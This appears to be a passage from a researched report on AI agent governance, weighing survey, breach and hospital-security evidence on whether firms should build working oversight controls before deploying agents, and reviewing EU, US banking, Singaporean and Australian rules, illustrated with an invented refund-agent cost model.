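Below board level, 51% of Zapier's respondents said one dedicated team was responsible for AI governance, and 41% said responsibility varied by department. Respondents could name several parties as accountable for a failed workflow: 57% named a central AI team, 51% the people operating the workflow, and 46% whoever had built or configured it. Sharing responsibility isn't necessarily a mistake, but in the refund agent's case it becomes a problem if each of the two owners assumes the other has tested the payment limit. Nearly one in four of the executives said accountability was shared but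 inconsistently assigned.

Split responsibility therefore seems common. It is less certain that this makes companies deploy earlier, because Zapier's survey didn't compare launch dates at companies with and without a clear owner.

### What only real use teaches

A good reason to deploy before every control is finished is that the company can't know which controls it needs until people use the agent. The refund shop could test its agent on a thousand old requests and still not discover that real customers send photographs of the wrong blender, reply to a refusal with a second claim, or ask for half their money back because the jug is slightly cracked.

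A limited trial with real requests would show the shop which refunds need approval. For four weeks, the agent could read requests and draft refunds while staff made every payment themselves. The shop might find that staff rarely change drafts for ordinary appliances, whatever the price, but correct a third of those for refurbished goods. Approval should then depend on the type of product as well as the €200 threshold. If the shop had spent those weeks perfecting the threshold, it would have built the wrong control and had to rebuild it later.

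In the model, R is the extra cost of building controls after launch. R shrinks if controls built before launch would need replacing anyway. If R is zero, the company's gain from deploying first rises from $210,000 to $360,000. But the harm to outsiders doesn't change, and the overall result is still a loss of $120,000.

A limited deployment can do better than full deployment or waiting. Suppose it brings in only $60,000 a month but cuts the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 0.2%, and the remaining controls cost $50,000 extra later. Over six months, the company gains 6 × ($60,000 − $4,000) − $50,000, or $286,000, more than it would from full deployment. After outsiders' expected losses are subtracted, the overall gain is still $238,000. These numbers are invented, and a limited version that saved almost nothing would be less attractive. But many agents do useful work with little power,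 as the read-only agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* show.

Firms often seem to deploy AI in a reduced form. Lagonsin reports that 81.6% of organisations had done so for security reasons. According to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*, the companies with stronger outcomes in Deloitte's survey scaled gradually and built governance alongside deployment. This association doesn't show that the approach caused the stronger outcomes, since companies with patient managers may do better at many things.

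The argument is also limited because companies can learn a lot before launch. In EY's September survey, 92% of the organisations that formally reviewed deployments found problems. Some of these may be as minor as missing paperwork, but a company that skips the review will learn about some of the serious ones from its customers.

### When deploying first fails

A firm can learn from real use only if the mistakes are small enough to correct, so this doesn't work for agents that can take irreversible actions. The firm can reject a bad draft, but it can't reliably recover a payment or recall an email that contains somebody's address. A manager at OneTrust says in PPC Land's *OneTrust forecasts 5 governance shifts for AI accountability in 2026* that AI "offers no easy rollback when things go wrong". This doesn't apply to agents that only read and draft, since they have nothing to roll back. It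 does apply to agents that pay, publish or delete, so a firm has to set hard limits on those before deploying them.

Broad access makes a single mistake more expensive and more likely to affect outsiders. EconoTimes's figures from the survey by EY and Oxford Economics imply that at least 35% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions without full monitoring, detection and recovery. Some of these organisations may have those safeguards for the agents that make such decisions and lack them only for harmless agents.

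The damage also depends on how quickly somebody can stop the agent. In a European poll by ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security specialists, most organisations couldn't say how quickly they could halt an AI system in a crisis. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved cost limits. They might act faster in an emergency. But if the refund shop's agent paid forty false refunds of €140 every hour and the shop took three days to stop it, the shop would lose about €403,000.

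Deploying early to learn from mistakes only works if the company notices them. If the agent overpays 300 customers a day by €5 each, few of them will complain, and the shop will lose about €270,000 over six months without learning anything. From the first day, the shop therefore needs a usable log and someone to compare a sample of refunds with the returns policy.

Executives who say they refine governance as they go may be running a careful trial or just postponing the work. A company running a careful trial can name the control that must pass a test before the agent gets more access, and the person who will withdraw the agent if it fails.

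## Does stronger oversight reduce failures?

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of surveyed companies with a live customer-facing agent had rolled one back or shut one down because of a governance failure. Among companies that called their guardrails fully mature, 81% had done so. These figures seem to contradict the assumption behind waiting to deploy, which is that agents fail less often, or less badly, once their controls work.

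Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, commissioned the survey of 2,527 directors and executives in January 2026. All worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying customer-facing AI or planning to, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that about 62% had agents in production, so the 74% is a share of roughly 1,570 companies. That 74% includes the companies with mature guardrails, so the gap between them and the rest is more than seven points.

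The gap may partly reflect who answered. In Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. Technical leaders were also more confident in their company's readiness. If they were also more likely to call its guardrails mature, that would raise the 81% rollback rate even if maturity made no difference. The maturity ratings are subjective. In healthcare, 36% of top executives described their guardrails as fully mature, compared with 18% of directors and managers.

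### Why well-governed companies might stop more agents

Sinch's main explanation is better detection. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says the most advanced organisations are "seeing failures sooner". This is plausible, because a company has to notice a fault before it can shut down an agent over it.

A company with good oversight may also be more willing to stop an agent. Suppose two shops each notice forty suspicious refunds. In one, the engineer on call can withdraw the agent's payment key. In the other, only a director can, and she is on holiday, so the agent keeps running. Only the first shop would report a rollback. About 17% of companies with live agents said they had stopped one because of a lack of auditability. Some of them may have stopped an agent that had done nothing wrong because they were unable to check.

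Companies with mature guardrails may also have more agents. Sinch asked whether an agent had "ever" been rolled back, so each additional agent raises the chance that a company will answer yes. If a company has four agents and each has a 29% chance of a rollback, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.71⁴, or about 75%. For a second company with eight agents at 19% each, it is 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81%. The second company is more likely to report a rollback even though each of its agents is a third less likely to be rolled back.

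Sinch's data partly support this explanation. In financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity made a company twice as likely to be at the most advanced level of deployment. However, the industry's overall rollback rate was 69%, below the average.

The word "ever" also leaves the order of events unclear. A company that shut down an agent in 2025 and then built excellent controls would count towards the 81%. Replit, Railway and Amazon all added controls after a failure.

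Finally, the governance may not work. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026) leans towards this view, although it conflicts with the company's explanation about detection. Sinch recommends better communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deployment, reported in *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026). But confident companies had as many rollbacks as the others, so the correlation isn't evidence that infrastructure prevents failures.

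Some of these companies surely have policies that no working control enforces. But the 81% isn't evidence of that, because it could be just as high if their controls worked well.

### Recorded failures and real failures

Better detection alone can make failures seem more common when they have become less common. In this invented example, oversight prevents four of every ten failures and makes the rest much easier to notice.

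| | Weak oversight | Strong oversight |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 10 | 6 |
| Share noticed | 40% | 90% |
| Recorded failures | 4 | 5.4 |
| Unnoticed failures | 6 | 0.6 |

Suppose a company strengthens its oversight, and its true failures fall from ten to six while the share it notices rises from 40% to 90%. The number of recorded failures is the number of true failures multiplied by the share noticed, so it would rise from 4 to an average of 5.4. That is a 35% increase, even though true failures fell by 40%. With six true failures, the company would record more than the original four whenever it noticed over two-thirds of them.

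The fall in unnoticed failures, from 6 to 0.6, may matter more than the fall in total failures, because an error nobody notices can recur for months.

A company can estimate what share of failures it notices by planting some itself. If the refund shop adds 100 wrong refunds to the queue and staff or monitors catch 90, it can divide its 5.4 recorded failures by 0.9 to estimate the true figure at 6. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

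### What data from breached companies can show

Missing access controls are very common among organisations whose AI systems have been breached. IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM (2026), which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it. About one in five of the organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Of these, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). In the previous year's report, 13% of organisations had AI breaches, and 97% of those organisations lacked such controls (IBM, 2025).

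The 92% of breached companies that lacked access controls doesn't show that the controls prevent breaches, because we also need to know how many companies without a breach lacked them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have an AI breach, and 92 of those 100 lacked controls. If 920 of the 1,000 companies lacked controls, the breach rate is 10% with or without them, and the controls appear useless. If 500 lacked them, the rate is 18.4% without controls and 1.6% with them.

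IBM's report includes a partial comparison of organisations with and without AI access controls. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that only 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. If "proper" controls mean the same thing in both figures, about 361 of the 602 organisations lacked them, including about 110 of the 120 with an AI breach. On that assumption, AI breaches affected about 30% of the organisations without controls and 4% of those with them.

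That is a large difference, but every organisation in the study had at least one breach, so the comparison is between AI breaches and other breaches. Large banks, for example, might be more likely than other companies to have AI access controls, and might also suffer more ordinary breaches because they hold valuable data. AI breaches would then make up a smaller share of the banks' breaches even if the controls did nothing. This effect would have to be very strong to produce the whole difference. Hindsight about which controls were "proper" may also contribute to the difference.

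Access controls on a model also would not block every route into it. Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of the AI breaches, and cloud misconfigurations caused another 27%.

More than half of the breached organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach. Research on hospitals offers some evidence on whether investing after a failure works as well as investing before one.

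### Investing before or after a breach

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security investments that American healthcare organisations made before a breach with those they made in response to one. The study used data on 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate of failure among organisations that haven't failed yet. One version measured investment by the estimated cost of the controls and had 3,982 observations. Each additional unit of investment made before a breach was associated with a 4% lower failure rate (a hazard ratio of 0.960). For investment made after a breach, the ratio was 0.998, which is practically no effect. They don't specify the size of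 a unit in their results table, so the 4% can't be converted into the value of a particular control.

The evidence that early investment helps is stronger than the evidence that it helps more than late investment. On the model's logarithmic scale, the estimated effect is −0.041 for early investment (standard error 0.017) and 0.002 for late investment (standard error 0.018). If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.043 has a standard error of about 0.025, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

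The organisations that invested after a breach may also have already been weaker or more attractive targets. Kwon and Johnson applied a statistical correction for such differences, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check. They also found that external regulatory pressure reduced the benefit of early investment, raising the ratio from 0.960 to about 0.99 (0.960 × 1.032).

Kwon and Johnson class a control as proactive if it was added before a failure, while the debate about AI agents is about whether controls are in place before deployment. Suppose the refund shop launches its agent in March, adds a payment limit in May and has its first incident in June. The limit would count as proactive, even though the agent ran without it for two months. The study's result is a reason to add missing controls before something goes wrong, but it isn't direct evidence for finishing them before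 launch.

### Security for show

The quality of a control may matter as much as its timing. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds security into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, which mainly makes the hospital look responsible. The paper compares symbolic adoption to a burglar alarm sticker on a house without an alarm.

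Angst and colleagues followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many of ten security technologies each one used, from antivirus software to iris scanners. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. The researchers labelled the group with the steep rise symbolic and the other substantive, but they had no direct measure of whether a hospital's adoption was symbolic. As they had predicted, hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to be small, old and run for profit. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the substantive group, contrary to their prediction.

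The table shows how the odds of a breach changed with each additional technology. Each 2013 figure is the 2005 effect plus eight years of the estimated yearly change.

| Hospitals | Effect in 2005 (log odds) | Yearly change | Implied change in odds, 2005 | Implied change in odds, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 | 0.02 | +40% | +65% |
| Substantive | 0.38 | 0.02 | +46% | +72% |
| Symbolic | −0.12 | 0.06 | −11% | +43% |

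Across all hospitals, more security technology was associated with more breaches, although Angst and colleagues had expected it to reduce them. They conclude that symbolic adoption makes security investments less effective, because the association worsened over time only among symbolic adopters. But the difference between the two groups' yearly changes could be due to chance, and by 2013 each additional technology was still associated with a larger increase in the odds of a breach among substantive adopters than among symbolic ones.

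The model predicts that hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to have a breach than those in the substantive group, by 0.3 percentage points in 2005 and 38 points in 2013. Not all of that growth can be credited to substantive adoption, because the model used the breaches themselves to sort the hospitals into groups. The symbolic group must have been small, probably about a twentieth of the sample, because only 2% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013.

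Angst and colleagues suggest that well-publicised security may attract hackers. Better detection seems at least as likely an explanation, because one of the ten technologies was intrusion detection and the study includes only reported breaches. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one in ten breaches is discovered. Their results barely changed when they tested whether breaches had led hospitals to buy more security.

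Even the number of breaches depends on how researchers count them. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with a breach, while Angst and colleagues found 515 in the same databases. Angst and colleagues think one reason is that they counted every hospital in a health system when the parent organisation had a breach. Their total of 938 breaches therefore includes many from the same event.

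The distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption still applies well to agents. The refund shop's written €200 limit is symbolic until the payment system enforces it. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance did not affect actual security in operationally mature organisations.

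The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. The hospitals' firewalls and antivirus software mainly kept intruders out, while an agent's controls have to restrict a system the company has given access. Hospitals also had to disclose breaches of patient data, but a shop can usually keep an agent's mistakes private.

Among the substantive adopters, the likelihood of a breach levelled off only after at least a year. If controls on agents also take time to become part of daily work, a monitor installed just before launch may not be fully effective at first.

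### A staggered rollout

A company could get much better evidence by introducing a control in stages and choosing the order at random. Suppose a retailer uses the same refund agent in twelve regional units, can install a new monitor in one unit a month, and draws lots for the order. In the sixth month, six units have the monitor and six don't, but all twelve have the same season, returns policy and agent version. If an update improves every agent at once, both groups improve, so the retailer won't mistake the update's effect for the monitor's.

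Independent auditors should count failures by checking a random sample of refunds from every unit, without knowing which units have the monitor. They should report errors per thousand refunds, so that units don't look worse just because they process more refunds. The retailer shouldn't count failures from the monitor's alerts, because units without the monitor would produce no alerts. Testing before launch can't replace the audits, since many agents have passed internal tests and then failed with customers.

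If the monitor cuts wrong refunds from 10 to 6 per thousand, the auditors would need to check about 7,800 refunds made with the monitor and 7,800 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spread over a year, that is about 110 refunds per unit each month. They would need more if error rates vary a lot between units.

Serious incidents are too rare for one retailer to study. Detecting a fall in the monthly risk from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 months of company data with stronger oversight and another 2,300 without it, or nearly 400 companies in total for a year. A vendor with thousands of customers could make this comparison by switching on a new control for a randomly chosen group first. It shouldn't delay a control that prevents severe or irreversible harm just to have a comparison group.

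To test whether timing matters, the retailer would need to randomise when each unit gets the monitor for a new agent. All twelve units could launch a low-risk version on the same day, six with the monitor and six that get it three months later. The auditors would keep checking both groups for at least another year. If the groups have the same error rate once both have the monitor, the delay caused extra errors only during the first three months. If the early group still makes fewer errors a year later, perhaps because its staff got used to acting on alerts from the start, the delay also caused errors after the monitor was added.

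## Do rules make firms build oversight first?

A law that requires working controls before launch could affect a firm in three ways, one of which leaves its oversight lag unchanged. Suppose that without the law, the refund shop would launch its agent on 1 March and finish testing its controls on 1 September.

| The shop's response to the law | Launch | Controls pass their tests | Oversight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
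| It delays the launch | 1 September | 1 September | None |
| It brings the controls forward | 1 March | 1 March | None |
| It produces only paperwork | 1 March | 1 September | 6 months |

In all three cases, the shop could tell a surveyor that its governance was in place before launch.

The earlier cost model, with its invented numbers, illustrates when a company would choose each response. In that model, launching without controls left the company $210,000 better off than waiting six months. Suppose it could instead have working controls immediately by spending an extra H on engineers, and that these controls would remove the risk. Hurrying would then leave it $600,000 − H better off than waiting. Without a law, hurrying is the best choice only if H is below $390,000. If a law bans launching without controls, hurrying is better than waiting as long as H is below $600,000. But if inspectors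 only read documents, producing paperwork without working controls is cheaper than either hurrying or waiting.

### What the EU asks of firms that use AI

The EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the developers of AI systems and a shorter list on the firms that use them. The list applies to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, a firm that uses one has to:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
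- monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, as far as the firm controls them
- report serious incidents immediately to the developer, and then to the authorities.

These duties cover most of an oversight process. The main omission is limits on the agent's permissions, which a firm must set only if the developer's instructions or another law require them.

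Most of the duties also begin only when a firm starts using the system. The firm needs a competent overseer from the first day, but it doesn't have to show a regulator beforehand that this person can stop the system. The developer faces stricter checks before launch, and must build in logging and a means of human oversight and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A firm that builds a high-risk agent for its own use has both sets of duties. Public bodies, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

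None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products as a safety component, it is 2 August 2028. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the EU wanted technical standards and support to be ready before enforcement. In the meantime, firms can keep deploying the systems that the rules will cover.

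The Act as adopted in 2024 may even reward firms that deploy early. It exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A firm that launches a month before that date could therefore avoid duties it would have had if it launched afterward. But agents change so often that the exemption might not last long.

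### Which agents the Act leaves out

An agent that ranks job applicants, evaluates employees or decides who gets a personal loan is generally high-risk. The refund agent and most agents that write code, sort IT tickets or answer customers are not. The Act's creditworthiness category also excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

An agent that can only read and rank CVs would therefore fall under the duties, while one that can delete a company's live database usually would not. This fits the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and rights, since an unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job. But it means the high-risk category is a poor guide to how much damage an agent's permissions allow.

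*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that AI rules address the technology that existed when legislators drafted them, and neglect matters such as which tools an agent may use. The paper doesn't measure this gap, but the AI Act's categories fit its description.

Firms whose agents fall outside the high-risk category still have to comply with other laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required firms since 2018 to secure personal data and to assess particularly risky processing before it starts. The refund shop would have to prevent its agent from emailing one customer's record to another customer, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

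### Banks and validation before use

Bank supervisors have expected checks before use for much longer. Their rules on "model risk" cover quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. Before the bank relies on the formula, experts validate it by examining its design and assumptions and comparing its estimates with what borrowers did. The experts need enough independence to be objective and enough influence to force changes, which many heads of AI governance lack.

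In the United States, the main guidance from 2011 was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. If validation found significant deficiencies in a model, banks were to keep it out of use, or allow it only under tight constraints, until they had fixed the deficiencies.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies replaced that letter with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, validation still "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation, but the agencies then recommend informing the people affected, limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

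The new guidance is weaker in other respects. The agencies won't criticise a bank for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the earlier guidance applied to all banks, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

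The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to determine suitable controls for these systems. A large American bank therefore has more specific guidance on validating a loan formula than an agent that moves money.

The exclusion has a practical basis, since a bank can compare a default estimate with thousands of past loans, but an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a risk report from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC wrote that the industry's methods for validating advanced AI were still evolving and that banks might expand their use of agents to material financial decisions. Banks are known for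 building oversight before they deploy, but they will have reversed that order if they use agents for these decisions before settling how to validate them.

### What supervisors did about agents in 2026

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June, US supervisors were asking about AI during routine bank examinations. They wanted to understand how banks used it and were "not yet being prescriptive", according to people quoted in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes them.

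*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October, regulators in the United States and Europe were scrutinising banks' agents, their safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruptions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) likewise cites six people familiar with the regulators' efforts.

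Supervisors normally keep the results of individual bank examinations confidential, so the public learns more about their questions than about their findings. The questions are a sign of concern, but they aren't evidence of how many banks had tested their controls by the time they deployed AI agents.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that does cover agents. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" to include ordinary AI. Before deployment, a bank "may" document an agent's purpose, the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For agents that have more autonomy or could have more serious consequences, the bank may also test how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure.

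That is close to a complete oversight process, in roughly the right order. But the word "may" matters because, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. A bank could still feel pressure to comply, since it now knows what its examiner is likely to ask.

Some officials want firmer rules. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that had left AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

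### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, published its framework for agents in January 2026. In it, IMDA asks firms to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need to use it responsibly. IMDA also recommends testing agents before launch, releasing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards.

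Firms don't have to follow the framework, but existing law still holds them responsible for what their agents do. Voluntary guidance can help a company that wants good oversight but doesn't know how to build it. A small company, for example, could copy the approval checkpoints instead of inventing its own. Voluntary guidance has much less influence on a company that expects to profit from launching early because outsiders would bear most of the harm.

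The framework's case studies can't show how much difference it made, because Dayos and GovTech might have restricted their agents without it.

### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Australia's government announced new rules on 10 November 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching mandatory safety and security obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government was already preparing national AI standards, so the breach may have strengthened or sped up rules that were already coming.

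The reporting duty addresses what went wrong in this case, since OpenAI had documented the breach weeks before disclosing it. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) called OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, and recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed time limits. The government says it has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this commits it only to considering the duty.

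PM&C also argues that the market rewards companies for developing capable AI quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. Another recommendation is a criminal offence for a company that develops a model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the model's harmful conduct.

The proposals mainly target developers of the most advanced models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists security controls during development and deployment, risk assessments and outside evaluation among the planned requirements. These might have led OpenAI to restrict its research agent sooner, but they would do little to stop an Australian shop from giving a purchased agent an unlimited payment key. In a case like PocketOS's, the proposed offence would seem to apply to the model's developer, not to PocketOS or its cloud provider.

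### Comparing regulated sectors with others

If rules make firms build oversight first, banks and insurers should have shorter oversight lags than, say, retailers. Few surveys compare sectors on this. The closest is Sinch's own survey of large companies, in which the rollback rate among companies with live agents was 69% in financial services and 74% overall.

If a quarter of the companies with live agents were in finance, the rollback rate in the other sectors would be about 76%, and the seven-point gap would be somewhat larger than chance usually produces. But a lower rollback rate doesn't necessarily mean better oversight, and the survey didn't cover when any control started working.

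Even a survey that recorded dates could mislead if it covered only companies with live agents. Suppose strict rules led half of all banks not to deploy agents, and the other half had excellent controls. The results would suggest that the rules produced good oversight, but wouldn't show that they also delayed deployment at the other banks. Banks also differ from retailers in ways unrelated to AI rules, such as having employed fraud and audit teams for decades.

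The research firm Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) describes Bank of New York as a relatively advanced company, with staff who are ready to manage highly autonomous agents under tight regulation. The report adds that the bank hasn't yet captured the agents' full value. Strict rules evidently don't prevent a large bank from using agents, but they may discourage a smaller one that can't afford the same staff.

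Forrester also reports that more than half of enterprises have "agentic sprawl", an uncontrolled spread of agents, even after adopting a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. Forrester attributes this to the limits of policy documents, which can't stop an agent from using a tool. Symbolic adoption, like that suspected in some hospitals, could also explain the finding, or firms may have adopted the framework because their agents were already out of control. The NIST framework is voluntary, so this is only indirect evidence about what firms do under a binding law.

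Researchers could use the EU's postponed deadline to run a better study, following large employers that use one agent for recruitment, which the high-risk duties will cover, and another for customer service, which they mostly won't. Suppose that before December 2027, 30% of new agents of each kind have tested controls at launch, and that afterwards the share is 70% for recruitment and 40% for customer service. The ten-point rise in customer service would suggest that oversight was improving anyway. Subtracting it from the 40-point rise in recruitment would put the law's effect at about 30 points. The researchers would have to test the controls themselves to exclude those that exist only on paper, and count postponed and cancelled launches to measure delay.

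### Does prior review slow useful adoption?

Banks have long complained that rules slow them down. When the White House's science office asked how existing rules affected adoption, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, said its members want to innovate faster with AI. A lobby group's complaint is weak evidence that rules cause delays, but companies in several surveys also reported that reviews had delayed AI projects. Logging every autonomous action and justifying it to an auditor also costs money. Forrester calls this expense a "trust tax" and considers it too high at present.

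Delay can also harm people outside the firm. The OCC notes that agents can improve fraud detection and defence against cyberattacks. If a bank spends six months reviewing an agent that would have caught fraud, some customers lose money in the meantime. The earlier cost model did not include such benefits. In that model, launching before the controls were ready produced an overall loss of $270,000 over six months, so launching early would be better overall if the agent were worth more than $45,000 a month to outsiders.

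This is a good argument against giving every agent the same long review, but a weak one against reviewing agents before deployment, because a firm can match the review to what the agent could do. The OCC suggests basing an agent's risk level on the consequences of failure, its autonomy and how much human oversight it has, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

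Matching the length of a review to an agent's risk can save a lot of time. Suppose a company has 100 agents and a full review takes 30 working days. Fully reviewing all of them would take 3,000 days. If 70 low-risk agents need one day each, 20 medium-risk agents need five, and the other 10 need the full review, the total is 470 days (70 + 100 + 300). The company could use some of the time it saves to test the ten most dangerous agents more thoroughly.

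Sorting agents by risk works only if teams rate them honestly, and a team with a launch date has a reason to call its agent low-risk. The company can reduce this problem by basing the risk level on what an agent's credentials allow. If the refund agent's key lets it pay any amount, the agent needs the full review, even if its instructions limit refunds to €200. Once the payment system enforces that limit, the agent can move to a shorter review. This gives developers a reason to build the limit before launch, because their agent gets approved sooner.
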